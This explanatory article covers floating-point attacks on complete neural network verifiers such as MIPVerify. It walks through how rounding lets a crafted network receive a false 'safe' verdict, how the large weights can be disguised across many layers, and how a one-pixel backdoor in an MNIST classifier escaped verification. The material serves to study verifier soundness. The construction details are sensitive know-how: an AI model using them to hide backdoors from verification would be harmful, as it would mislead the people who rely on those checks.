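# Floating-Point Attacks on Complete Neural Network Verifiers

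## How a solver-based verifier reaches a verdict, and where rounding enters

Neural network verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns an input that violates it. Most complete verifiers calculate in floating point, the limited-precision arithmetic built into ordinary processors, as do the networks they examine. A floating-point attack exploits the rounding in this arithmetic by building a network, or finding an input to an ordinary one, for which the verifier answers "safe" although a violating input exists.

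Two groups demonstrated such attacks at about the same time, both against the verifier MIPVerify. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs without changing the network. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed the network itself. The danger is clearest when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier, since a false "safe" verdict can lead them to accept a bad network.

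### The property and the verdict

The networks are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. A hidden layer then replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. This operation, y = max(x, 0), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU classifier outputs one score per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score.

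Most of the attacks concern robustness. A network is robust at an image, for a given radius ε, if it gives the same class to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε and stay within the valid range, usually 0 to 1. Researchers study robustness because of adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but which the network misclassifies. A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) pointed out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, which introduced MIPVerify, that new classes of attack have often defeated defences that looked successful when they were published.

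Tjeng and colleagues distinguish complete from incomplete verifiers by the set of outputs each checks. An incomplete verifier checks an over-estimate of the set of scores the network can produce from the permitted region. If the over-estimate contains no violation, the network is safe. If it does contain one, the violation may be an artefact of the over-estimate, so the verifier returns "unknown". A complete verifier checks the exact set, so it always reaches a definite answer if given enough time, although in practice a time limit leaves some questions unresolved.

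"Complete" in this sense means that the verifier will return an answer, while soundness concerns whether that answer is right. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. By those definitions, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "safe" whenever it finds none is complete but unsound. MIPVerify's claim to be both sound and complete rests on a mathematical argument about its encoding of the network, and that argument assumes exact arithmetic.

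### The network as a mixed-integer program

Linear programming (LP) finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), some of the variables must also be whole numbers. MIPVerify encodes the network as a MILP problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. Most of the published work uses the commercial solver Gurobi.

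The weights and biases of a layer are already linear and carry over as they stand. Only the ReLU needs a device. Suppose its input x is known to lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. If l ≥ 0, the output always equals x and the ReLU does nothing. In the remaining case Tjeng and colleagues introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and impose four inequalities:

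- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

For example, take a network with two inputs, p and q, and one ReLU with input x = 2p − 3q + 0.5 and output y. Class A has a constant score of 0.5, and class B has the score y. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, x and y are both 0.3, so the network answers A by a margin of 0.2. Now let each input vary by up to ε = 0.1. The smallest possible x is l = 2(0.4) − 3(0.5) + 0.5 = −0.2, and the largest is u = 2(0.6) − 3(0.3) + 0.5 = 0.8. The last two inequalities become y ≤ 0.8a and y ≤ x + 0.2(1 − a).

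When a = 0, the first of these constraints forces y to 0, and y ≥ x then allows only x ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then allows only x ≥ 0. The two values of a therefore reproduce the two halves of the ReLU exactly.

The solver can now look for the smallest margin by which the right class beats its best rival anywhere in the region. Jia and Rinard write this minimum as L*, and the network is robust if L* > 0. In the example the minimum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, at p = 0.6 and q = 0.3. The network is not robust at this radius, and that pair of inputs is a counterexample. (At ε = 0.02 the largest x would be 0.4 and the smallest margin 0.1, a correct "safe".)

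Tjeng and colleagues treat the same question as a feasibility problem. They add the constraint that some other class outscores the right one, and the network is robust exactly when no input satisfies all the constraints. The tool's current documentation, MIPVerify's *Single Image*, describes both styles. The "worst" objective finds the adversarial example with the largest gap in favour of a wrong class, and the default, "closest", finds the one nearest to the original image. Under the default, "safe" means the solver has reported the constraints infeasible.

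### Finding the bounds

The encoding needs l and u for every ReLU before the main search begins, and MIPVerify computes them in a presolve step. Good bounds are worth the effort of computing them because they can make verification much faster. Tjeng and colleagues tested a convolutional classifier for MNIST handwritten digits, with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. On average, the bounds established that all but about 121 of the ReLUs were always active or always inactive, and each image took 3.52 seconds. When they replaced l and u in the encoding with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the mean time rose to 4,598 seconds.

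Zombori and colleagues describe three stages of presolve, from fast and loose to slow and tight.

*Interval arithmetic* uses only the previous layer's bounds. To compute an upper bound, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound, then adds the products and the bias, as in the example above. The first layer's bounds cannot be tightened, because the network's inputs vary independently. In deeper layers, the bounds can be loose. For example, if two units both output p, and p is between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

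*Linear programming* takes all the earlier layers into account but lets each a be any number from 0 to 1. This makes the problem much easier to solve and introduces a small error in a safe direction. In the example, the true output at x = 0.2 is 0.2, but with a = 0.4 the relaxed inequalities allow any y up to 0.32. The solver maximises over every real behaviour of the network and some impossible ones, so the bound it finds may be above the true maximum but cannot be below it.

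*The full MILP* restores the whole-number requirement. If the solver runs to completion, it gives the best possible bound, but the running time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. The solver also maintains a proven limit on the answer that improves during the search, so MIPVerify can stop early and use the limit reached so far.

MIPVerify moves to a slower stage only if the sign of x is still undetermined. Tjeng and colleagues stopped at LP in their experiments, but the current default goes on to the full MILP, with a limit of 20 seconds per solve under Gurobi. According to MIPVerify's *Core Operations*, if a solve ends with neither an optimum nor a timeout, the tool falls back to the interval-arithmetic bound.

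These bounds affect the verdict as well as the speed. For over 95% of the test images on the MNIST classifier just described, the solver reached its verdict without branching on a single 0/1 variable, so the presolve had left it little to do. A bound that is too loose does not affect correctness, but one that is too tight can exclude a counterexample. If the presolve in the small example returned u = 1.5 instead of 0.8, the encoding would still be exact, since a = 1 would still force y = x. If it returned u = 0.3, the inequality y ≤ 0.3a would exclude every input with x above 0.3, including the counterexample. The smallest margin would then come out as 0.2, and the verifier would return "safe" even if every later step were carried out perfectly.

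### Two sums in floating point

A floating-point number is a signed significand multiplied by a power of two. The two formats that matter here are binary64 (double precision), with 53 significant bits, and binary32 (single precision), with 24. They store 52 and 23 of those bits and leave the leading bit implicit. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to a representable number. By default it picks the nearest one and, in a tie, the one whose last bit is 0.

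Szász and colleagues illustrate the trouble with two sums. In binary64,

2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1,

working from left to right in both cases. From 2^53 upwards, neighbouring binary64 numbers lie 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 falls exactly between two of them and the tie rule sends it back to 2^53. The 1 has vanished before the subtraction takes place. In the second sum the large numbers cancel first and the 1 survives. In binary32 the same thing happens at 2^24, which means that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in binary32 and 1 in binary64.

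Absorption is the loss of a small number when it is added to a much larger one. It depends on the ratio of the two numbers, not their absolute size. In an example from Zombori and colleagues, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 comes to 0 in binary64, because the representable numbers near 10^20 are more than 16,000 apart. Gurobi's *Real Numbers are not Real* has an example with numbers close to 1. Adding 10^−16 to 1 twice leaves 1 unchanged, but adding the two small numbers together first and then adding their sum to 1 gives a result larger than 1.

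Each rounding error is tiny relative to the largest number in the sum, but it can be as large as the correct result. In the first sum, the correct result is 1 and the computed result is 0. The result of floating-point addition therefore depends on the sequence and grouping of the terms, and a formula for a neuron does not specify either.

### Where rounding enters

Rounding can affect a verdict at four points, three of them inside the verifier.

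Rounding first enters when the verifier constructs the constraints. Gurobi's *Guidelines for Numerical Issues* lists the rounding of coefficients at this stage first among the causes of numerical trouble, and Gurobi's *Avoid Rounding of Input* gives the example of the equations x − 6y = 1 and 0.333x − 2y = 0.333. The second is meant to be a third of the first, which would give the pair infinitely many solutions, such as x = 7, y = 1. But the solver uses the coefficients as written. It derives y = 0.1665x − 0.1665 from the second equation, substitutes that into the first, gets 0.001x = 0.001, and concludes that x = 1, y = 0 is the only solution. If the model also required y ≥ 1, the solver would correctly report that the constraints as written cannot all hold, even though the intended problem has a solution. A verifier does not round to three digits, but the bounds l and u that become coefficients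 in its inequalities are still rounded numbers. So are the weights it computes when it removes an always-active ReLU and merges the linear layers on either side.

Rounding can next enter during presolve, because the LP and MILP bounds come from a solver that works in binary64. The example with u = 0.3 shows the effect of a bound that is too tight. The developer of MIPVerify evidently met inconsistent bounds in practice. A user's adaptation of the tool's ReLU routine, posted on a programming forum under the title *Incorrect Infeasibility Status While Using MIPVerify*, retains a check for an upper bound that is below the lower one, with a comment attributing this to numerical error and citing a particular test image. When the check finds such a pair, the code falls back on interval arithmetic. The check cannot detect a wrong bound that is still consistent with the other bound.

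The solver then runs its main search, fixing the 0/1 variables one after another and solving a linear program at each step. Nobody outside the solver's maker knows the order of operations in this search. Zombori and colleagues note that the solver converts the network's sums into the sums it performs through many heuristics, often proprietary, and that this process is hard to control. The solver also treats a constraint as met when it is violated by less than a small tolerance, which is a separate source of false verdicts.

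Finally, rounding enters when the network runs. Deployed networks usually compute in binary32, not binary64, and the software library determines the order of addition. Jia and Rinard tested five implementations of the same convolution operation, all available through PyTorch, and found that their rounding errors differed. The order can also change between runs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists parallel execution, libraries that select an algorithm according to the current load, and optimisers that fuse neighbouring layers as sources of variation. ONNX, the standard file format in which verifiers receive a network, does not record the order of operations, so the file does not give a verifier enough information to reproduce the running network's arithmetic.

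Speed explains much of this. Processors have dedicated circuits for binary64, and according to Gurobi's documentation, more precise number formats are usually slower by a factor of 10 or even 100. Solvers based on logic, the other main family of complete verifiers, can in principle reason exactly about real or floating-point arithmetic, but Jia and Rinard found that those used for neural networks did not, for the sake of efficiency. Little has changed since. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) reports that few verifiers treat rounding rigorously, and that even tools with careful bounds may lose the guarantee when they call a MILP solver to become complete.

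### Theoretical and practical soundness

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, distinguishes rounding in the verifier's own computation from rounding in the network's execution. Each calls for a different remedy and corresponds to a different meaning of "sound".

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every "safe" verdict is true of the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if every "safe" verdict is true of the network as it runs, with its precision and order of operations. Their definition of practical soundness covers only inputs that the running network's number format can represent. If the order of operations varies, a single input may have several possible outputs, and "safe" then requires that all of them be acceptable.

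The earlier sums illustrate two kinds of failure. Suppose a neuron adds 2^53, 1 and −2^53, which sum to 1 in real arithmetic. A verifier that adds them in that order in binary64 gets 0, and a verdict that depends on the 0 may be false for the real-number network, a failure of theoretical soundness. Now suppose the neuron adds 2^24, 1 and −2^24, and the verifier uses exact fractions. The verifier correctly gets 1, but the network running in binary32 produces 0, so a "safe" verdict that needs the 1 is true in real arithmetic but may be false for the deployed program. As Szász and colleagues stress, more precision in the verifier does not prevent this second failure unless the deployed network has the same precision.

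Practical soundness also does not imply theoretical soundness. A slightly negative margin in real arithmetic can round to zero when the network runs, and a violating input may fall between two representable numbers. In both cases, the real-number network has a counterexample that the running network lacks. Zombori and colleagues think verification should cover the running network, and they consider this the more ambitious goal. That seems right for an engineer who plans to deploy the network, but the proof then covers only one implementation, whereas a proof about the real-number network does not depend on the implementation. Most published verifiers are designed for the real-number network, and those that use an ordinary floating-point solver are not guaranteed to be sound even for that network.

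One kind of false verdict is easy to detect. When a verifier returns a counterexample, anyone can run the network on it and check the output. Cordeiro and colleagues mention benchmark problems on which a verifier's counterexample turned out not to exist for the floating-point implementation.

A "safe" verdict cannot be tested this way, because it is a statement about every input in the region. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With 256 grey levels and ε = 0.1, each pixel can take at least 26 values, so the region contains more than 10^1,100 images. Testing them all is impossible in practice, and testing a sample is what verification was meant to improve on. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks. A violation can therefore always be demonstrated briefly, by giving the input, but no known method provides a short proof of safety in every case. Some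 newer verifiers write out a proof, built from lists of multipliers called Farkas certificates, that a separate program can check. MIPVerify's documented output consists of the model, the solver's status and, if one is found, the perturbed image. When the status is "infeasible", there is no image to check, so the user has to rely on the solver's status.

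## A small network whose cancelling weights fool MIPVerify

The simplest network in Zombori and colleagues' paper has one input and a few neurons, so its behaviour can be worked out by hand. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and assigns it to class 1 if x is at most 0.5 and to class 2 otherwise. MIPVerify wrongly reports that no input in the whole range belongs to class 1. The error comes from a sum like those in the previous section, which adds a very large number, its negative and 1.

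### The neurons

Three hidden neurons form a chain:

- A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- B = ReLU(σA + 1)
- C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)

Here σ is a negative number and ω is a very large positive one. The examples below use σ = −3 and ω = 2^54, about 1.8 × 10^16. The two outputs are y1 = C and y2 = ReLU(1 − 2C). The network predicts class 1 when y1 ≥ y2, that is, when C ≥ 1/3, and class 2 otherwise. The second output adds no information and is there only because MIPVerify requires one score per class.

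Neuron C has a bias of 1 and two weighted inputs, ωB and −ω × 1. The −ω is the weight on the connection from a fourth hidden neuron, not C's bias. That neuron has a constant input of 0 and a bias of 1, so it outputs 1 whatever x is.

For x from 0 to 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1, so the two large terms in C cancel, leaving C = 1. Beyond 0.5, A rises and B falls. C multiplies the gap between B and 1 by ω, so even a tiny drop in B makes the input to C very negative, and the ReLU turns it into 0.

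At x = 0.25, for instance, A = 0 and B = 1, so C = 2^54 − 2^54 + 1 = 1. The outputs are y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, so the predicted class is 1. At x = 0.75, A = 0.25 and B = −0.75 + 1 = 0.25. The input to C is 0.25 × 2^54 − 2^54 + 1, or about −1.35 × 10^16, so C = 0. The outputs are y1 = 0 and y2 = 1, so the predicted class is 2.

If a binary64 calculation adds the 1 to one of the large terms before those terms cancel, the 1 disappears and C becomes ReLU(ωB − ω).

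| | x = 0.25, exact | x = 0.75, exact | x = 0.25, 1 absorbed | x = 0.75, 1 absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C = y1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer | class 1 | class 2 | class 2 | class 2 |

Losing the 1 makes no difference at x = 0.75, where it is negligible beside −10^16, but at x = 0.25 the 1 is the entire result. Without the 1, C is 0 for every x, because B is at most 1 and so ωB − ω is at most 0. The network therefore never outputs class 1.

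### Why half the range changes class

Rounding errors usually matter only for inputs where two scores are almost equal. Here the error affects every x from 0 to 0.5, which is half of the input range. For these inputs, class 2's score minus class 1's score is −1 in exact arithmetic and +1 when rounding drops the 1. Zombori and colleagues describe the design as "a switch with two very distinct positions", which the rounding error turns on or off.

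The exact network has almost no boundary region where a small error could explain MIPVerify's wrong answer. C falls from 1 to 0 over an interval of length 1/(ω|σ|), about 1.9 × 10^−17 for the values used here. Neighbouring binary64 numbers just above 0.5 are about 1.1 × 10^−16 apart, so no binary64 input falls strictly inside that interval, and C is effectively a step function.

The parameter σ sets how steeply B falls. Zombori and colleagues require σ to be below −2 so that B covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. A is at most 0.5, so the smallest input to B is 1 + 0.5σ, and B reaches 0 within the permitted range only if σ is −2 or less.

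The step itself does not need that condition. With σ = −1, B would fall only to 0.5, but C would still drop to 0 just above x = 0.5. The MILP encoding suggests another reason for the condition, which the paper does not give. With σ = −1, the input to B lies between 0.5 and 1, so its ReLU has no effect and the encoding can replace B with 1 − A. The input to C then becomes ω(1 − A) − ω + 1, where the constants ω and −ω can cancel before the 1 is added. The same replacement is possible at σ = −2, where the smallest input to B is 0. Below −2, the input to B can have either sign, so B has to remain a separate variable, and there is no constant +ω to cancel −ω.

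### The running network adds the bias last

Zombori and colleagues assume that the running network sums a neuron's weighted inputs before adding its bias. At x = 0.25, neuron C then computes 2^54 − 2^54 = 0 and then 0 + 1 = 1, with no rounding. At the first binary64 number above 0.5, A is 2^−53 and B is 1 − 3 × 2^−53. The weighted inputs to C add up to −6, and the bias brings the total to −5, so C is correctly 0. For larger x, the sum is even more negative. The running network therefore gives the same class as the real-number network at every binary64 input.

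MIPVerify's "safe" verdict thus violates both theoretical and practical soundness. Binary32 can also represent 2^54 exactly, and adding the bias last produces the same cancellation and the same result of 1 as in binary64.

If the deployed program added the bias first, it would compute 1 + 2^54, lose the 1 to rounding, subtract 2^54 and get 0. It would then output class 2 for every input, so the verdict would be true of the program but still false of the real-number network.

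The attack needs the layer to add the bias last, which is common but not universal. PyTorch's *Program Listing for File linear.h* contains the code for an ordinary fully connected layer in the library's C++ interface. One branch multiplies the inputs by the weights and then adds the bias, as the attack needs. The other branch, which handles two-dimensional inputs with a bias, makes a single fused call because that is slightly faster, and the order of addition depends on the routine behind that call.

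Zombori and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that the person who submits a network for verification often also supplies the software that runs it. Verification covers the network's structure but not the order of its additions, so an attacker can choose an order that suits the attack. They also conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order, or any fixed rule for choosing one. In this network, if a library always added the bias first and then the inputs from left to right, the attacker could set the bias of C to 0 and supply the 1 through another constant neuron, placed last among the inputs.

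### One way to lose the 1

The verifier can lose the 1 even if it performs the operations in the same order as the running network. The following account is an illustration, because Zombori and colleagues did not trace the loss inside Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK. Gurobi and CPLEX are proprietary, but GLPK is open source.

When the network runs on x = 0.25, B equals 1, so ωB cancels −ω and adding the bias gives 1. In the verifier's constraints, B is an unknown, so a program cannot add ωB to −ω first, but it can add the constants −ω and 1. With ω = 2^54, their exact sum is −(2^54 − 1). Binary64 numbers of this size are 2 apart, so the sum lies halfway between −(2^54 − 2) and −2^54, and the tie rule rounds it to −2^54. The bias is lost, and ωB − ω + 1 becomes ωB − ω.

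A solver could well carry out this step during presolve, because the constant neuron's output is a variable fixed at 1. According to *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024), presolving removes every fixed variable from the model. *Presolving for GPU-Accelerated First-Order LP Solvers* (2026) describes the same operation for linear programs, where the presolver substitutes the variable's value into the rest of the problem. Here the substitution would put −ω next to the 1.

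The 1 could be lost before the solver receives the problem. According to *Layers*, a page of MIPVerify's documentation, the code for a fully connected layer simplifies each expression while building it. The documented formula adds the bias last, but that order preserves the 1 only when ωB is a number that can cancel −ω.

Once the 1 is lost, MIPVerify reaches the false verdict without a search. B is at most 1, so interval arithmetic gives 0 as the upper bound on the input to C. With that bound, MIPVerify fixes the output of C at 0 and does not compute a lower bound. The network's outputs are then y1 = 0 and y2 = 1. A counterexample would need y1 ≥ y2, and the solver correctly reports that this is infeasible. The true upper bound on the input to C is 1, so this is a case of the overly tight bound described in the previous section.

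The illustration also shows why ω = 2^54 is a natural starting value. At ω = 2^53, adding 1 to +ω loses the 1, but adding it to −ω does not, because binary64 can represent 2^53 − 1 exactly. Whether the attack works would then depend on whether the 1 is added to +ω or −ω first. At 2^54, both additions lose the 1. This is consistent with Zombori and colleagues' remark that smaller values of ω do not guarantee a successful attack.

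### The test with three solvers

Zombori and colleagues tested the attack on MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. They drew 500 random values of σ between −15 and −2 and paired each with 17 values of ω, the powers of two from 2^54 to 2^70. This gives 8,500 networks for each solver.

For every network, MIPVerify had to determine whether the input 0.75 has an adversarial example within a radius of 1. Since valid inputs lie between 0 and 1, this radius covers the entire input range. The correct answer is yes, because all inputs from 0 to 0.5 are counterexamples, and the nearest is 0.25 away. MIPVerify returned "infeasible" for every combination with all three solvers.

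The 8,500 networks are variations on a single sum, so the test establishes that the attack works without careful tuning, and not that it takes many forms. The agreement between the solvers is more informative. Gurobi and CPLEX are separate commercial products and GLPK is an open-source one, so a defect peculiar to one of them cannot explain the result. Either all three lose the 1 in a similar way, or MIPVerify loses it before they start. The test cannot tell these apart, since it records only the final verdict. (Solver tolerances, which a later section covers, may also affect problems with coefficients this large.)

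Zombori and colleagues also briefly tested other complete verifiers on the same network, with mixed results. They call these measurements preliminary because they ran each tool's public code without tuning it.

- ReluVal, which tracks symbolic expressions with upper and lower bounds and widens those bounds to allow for rounding, found the counterexample in every setting they tried.
- Neurify, a faster successor to ReluVal that also solves linear programs, missed the counterexamples when the radius was above about 0.85 but found them at smaller radii.
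- Nnenum, which follows geometric sets of values through the network, gave the right answer at a radius of 0.1. Zombori and colleagues then added a neuron to the first layer, so that C was 1 only for x between about 0.475 and 0.5. For the input 0.55 and the same radius, nnenum answered "safe", although that whole strip lies within the region.

ReluVal's success suggests that allowing for rounding in the bounds can defeat this attack, but it does not show that the tool is reliable in general. Zombori and colleagues read its code and found that it widens intervals by a fixed constant, whatever the size of the numbers, and does not protect the coefficients of its symbolic expressions from rounding. They thought someone could probably design an attack specifically for ReluVal.

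### Spreading the large weight over many layers

This attack is easy to spot by looking at the weights. Trained networks do not normally contain weights of 10^16, and a neuron with a constant input of zero serves no ordinary purpose. Anyone who ran the network on a few random inputs would also see both classes, because the switch responds to half of all inputs. To avoid detection, an attacker would need a rarer trigger, like that of the backdoor in the next section, and would also need to hide the weights.

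Zombori and colleagues hid the large weights by replacing each with a product of small ones. They inserted n extra layers between B and C, with one neuron per layer on the path from B and another on the path from the constant neuron. The inputs and weights on these paths are positive until the last connection, so the extra ReLUs change nothing and each path multiplies its starting value by each weight in turn. To make the constant neuron's input less suspicious, they also replaced its fixed zero with the output of a neuron whose ReLU is inactive over the whole range, such as ReLU(x − 2).

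For n = 20 and ω = 2^54, the typical weight is the 20th root of 2^54, or about 6.5. For n = 50, it is about 2.1. To make the weights look less regular, Zombori and colleagues drew each one from a normal distribution centred on the typical value, with a standard deviation of a quarter of that value, and redrew any negative weights. They then set the last weight on each path so that the weights multiply to ω on one side and −ω on the other.

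The two computed products have to match exactly, because binary64 numbers just below 2^54 are 2 apart, so even the smallest mismatch would be twice the 1 that the attack depends on. At least 70% of the networks had matching products on the first attempt, and an attacker who fails can try again with another random seed.

For every ω above 2^54, MIPVerify again returned "infeasible" in all cases, at both depths and with all three solvers. At ω = 2^54 there were a few exceptions. The table gives the percentage of networks that fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers.

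| Range of σ | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| −15 to −10 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| −10 to −6 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| −6 to −4 | 98.6 | 95.9 |
| −4 to −3 | 92.3 | 97.3 |
| −3 to −2 | 96.0 | 98.7 |

The lowest success rate, 92.3%, probably means little. A range one unit wide should contain about 38 of the 500 random values of σ, so that rate corresponds to about three failures. The success rate shows no clear trend with σ or with the number of layers.

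Zombori and colleagues do not explain the exceptions, but the constant folding described above would produce them. Because the last weight is rounded, the computed product on a path is sometimes 2^54 − 2 instead of 2^54. If this happens on both paths, the products still match and the network passes the generator's check. The verifier then folds 1 into −(2^54 − 2). The exact sum, −(2^54 − 3), is again halfway between two binary64 numbers, but the tie rule now selects −(2^54 − 4). Adding 1 therefore changes the constant by 2 instead of leaving it unchanged, which makes the counterexample visible to the verifier.

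A rough calculation supports this explanation. If rounding errors are evenly distributed and the products of the other weights follow the usual logarithmic distribution of leading digits, the product on a path is 2^54 − 2 about 14% of the time. The two paths then match in about 76% of networks, consistent with the reported "at least 70%". About 2.5% of the matching networks have 2^54 − 2 on both paths, which is close to the exception rates in most rows of the table. At 2^55 and above, neighbouring numbers are at least 4 apart, so the 1 is lost to rounding whichever way the products round, and there should be no exceptions. The tests found none, though this is only indirect evidence of what the software does.

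The disguise can also make the "infeasible" verdict true of the real-number network and false only of the running one. The products match when computed in binary64, but almost never in exact arithmetic. Rounding the last weight can by itself shift the exact product by up to 2 when ω = 2^54, and by up to about 131,000 when ω = 2^70. If the difference between the paths is positive, the real-number network has a C well above 1 for x up to 0.5, and it has counterexamples there. If the difference is negative and larger than 1 in magnitude, C is 0 everywhere and the real-number network has no counterexample. For large ω the two cases should be about equally common, so many of the disguised networks that count as successful attacks show failures of practical soundness alone. The undisguised network avoids this ambiguity because its large weights are exact powers of two that cancel in any arithmetic.

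The attack can still be detected when the weights are small. The values inside the network still grow towards 10^16 from layer to layer, so recording each neuron's output on a single ordinary input would reveal them. A chain of 20 or 50 layers with two neurons each is also an unusual architecture for classifying a single number. Zombori and colleagues expected an arms race between disguise and detection, and wanted only to show that an attacker can make detection harder. They suggested further steps, such as adding negative weights that lead to neurons with no effect on the output. They also proposed imitating the distribution of the original weights when the attacker is modifying a larger, legitimate network.

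## A backdoor in a digit classifier that verification missed, and the weight-noise test

The small network of the previous section has no practical use by itself, so Zombori and colleagues built it into a working classifier of handwritten digits. It acts as a switch that changes the classifier's answers when one pixel is slightly brighter than usual. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger with a chosen pattern in the input. MIPVerify reported the same robustness figure for the altered classifier as for the original, although the altered one is not robust at any of the test images.

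### The switch inside the classifier

The classifier, WK17a, has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 units. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's training method made it resistant to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Tjeng and colleagues measured MIPVerify's speed on this network, which has 4,804 ReLUs.

The trigger is the brightness p of the top-left pixel. This pixel is black (p = 0) in every MNIST image, and the backdoor becomes active when p exceeds 0.05. On a scale of 0 to 255, grey level 13 is enough, which is hard to tell from black by eye. With the weights that Zombori and colleagues give in their diagram, the chain of neurons becomes:

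- A = ReLU(1 − 20p)
- B = ReLU(1 − 2A)
- C = ReLU(10^17 B − 10^17 + 1)

On an ordinary image, A is 1, B is 0 and C is 0. When p passes 0.05, A is 0 and B is 1, so the two large terms cancel and C is 1. Another neuron, D = ReLU(1 − 2C), is 1 when C is 0 and 0 when C is 1. This neuron was the redundant output y2 in the small network, but the backdoor does not work without it.

A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position in the image, so Zombori and colleagues could not add a single neuron to it. They added a whole filter for each neuron of the switch and used that filter's output at only one position. C is in the fully connected layer and takes one input from each of two added filters.

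C and D then select between two versions of the classifier's scores. Zombori and colleagues found by experiment that WK17a's ten scores always lie between −1,000 and 1,000. They added 1,000 to each, which makes them all positive, and fed them into a new layer of 20 neurons. If s_i is the raised score for digit i, ten of these neurons hold the original scores and ten hold the scores moved along by one digit:

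- original copy: ReLU(s_i − 2000C)
- shifted copy: ReLU(s_(i−1) − 2000D), where digit 0 takes the score of digit 9

Every raised score is below 2,000, so subtracting 2,000 makes it negative and the ReLU turns it into 0. Exactly one of C and D is 1, so this happens to exactly one of the two copies. The last layer then adds the copies.

Suppose WK17a correctly recognises a 7 and gives that digit its highest score, 12. Adding 1,000 to all ten scores raises this one to 1,012 without changing which is highest. With a black corner pixel, the shifted copy is 0 and the output for 7 is 1,012, so the answer is still 7. With p = 0.06, the original copy is 0 and the output for 8 is 1,012, so the answer becomes 8. Zombori and colleagues chose the one-digit shift only as an example, and the same switch could trigger any other behaviour.

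### 4.38% instead of 100%

Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify with Gurobi on the altered network over the MNIST test set, at a radius of 0.1. They measured the adversarial error, which is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies either as given or after some permitted change. MIPVerify computed an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same figure that Tjeng and colleagues had published for the clean network. WK17a misclassifies 1.89% of the unchanged images, so MIPVerify found counterexamples for about another 2.5% and returned "safe" for the rest.

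The true error rate under the permitted changes is 100%. Raising the corner pixel to just above 0.05 uses about half the permitted change and moves the network's answer on any correctly classified image to the next digit. Images the network already misclassifies count as errors anyway. The "safe" verdicts, which covered more than 95% of the test set, were therefore all false.

The two figures agree exactly because the verifier loses the 1 in C, and so treats C as 0 and D as 1 for every input. The shifted copy is then always 0, which leaves only WK17a's own scores, each raised by 1,000. In effect, MIPVerify verified the clean classifier. Its verdicts were wrong for the altered network in real arithmetic, and also wrong for the network as it runs, provided the program adds the bias last.

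Measuring accuracy would not have exposed the backdoor either. The altered network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly, the same as the clean one, because no test image has a bright corner pixel. The version that Zombori and colleagues verified contains undisguised weights of 10^17 and −10^17, but an attacker could spread these over extra layers, as in the small network.

### Other verifiers on the same network

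Zombori and colleagues also tried three other verifiers on the backdoored classifier. Two, Neurify and nnenum, had already given some wrong answers on the small network. The third, RefinePoly, combines a MILP solver with DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier designed to account for rounding. They could not test ReluVal, which had found the counterexample in the small network, because it did not support convolutional layers.

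| Verifier | Images tested | Wrongly "safe" | Undecided | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 980 | 180 | 800 | 0 |
| RefinePoly | 980 | 33 | 947 | 0 |

These trials were preliminary, like those on the small network, and the Neurify result is the hardest to interpret. Zombori and colleagues had to fix an indexing bug before Neurify would run, and they saw infinities and "not a number" values among its bounds, so the fault may lie in the implementation. On the clean network, Neurify stopped with errors on some images and never finished on others. Nnenum ran with a limit of one minute per image, which may explain some of its undecided cases.

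RefinePoly had proved 928 of the same 980 images safe on the clean network, although Zombori and colleagues could not exactly reproduce its published results. On the backdoored network, it returned no decision for nearly all of them but falsely proved 33 safe. Undecided results are not errors, and such a large drop in proofs would make a careful user suspicious. The false proofs still matter because RefinePoly builds on DeepPoly, which is supposed to be sound for floating-point arithmetic. The likely weak point is the MILP solver that RefinePoly adds.

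A later test fits that reading. In 2025, Szász and colleagues repeated the 2021 attack on a range of verifiers. Those that rely on an optimiser, such as an LP or MILP solver, failed, but several that use bound propagation did not. Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer, without calling a solver.

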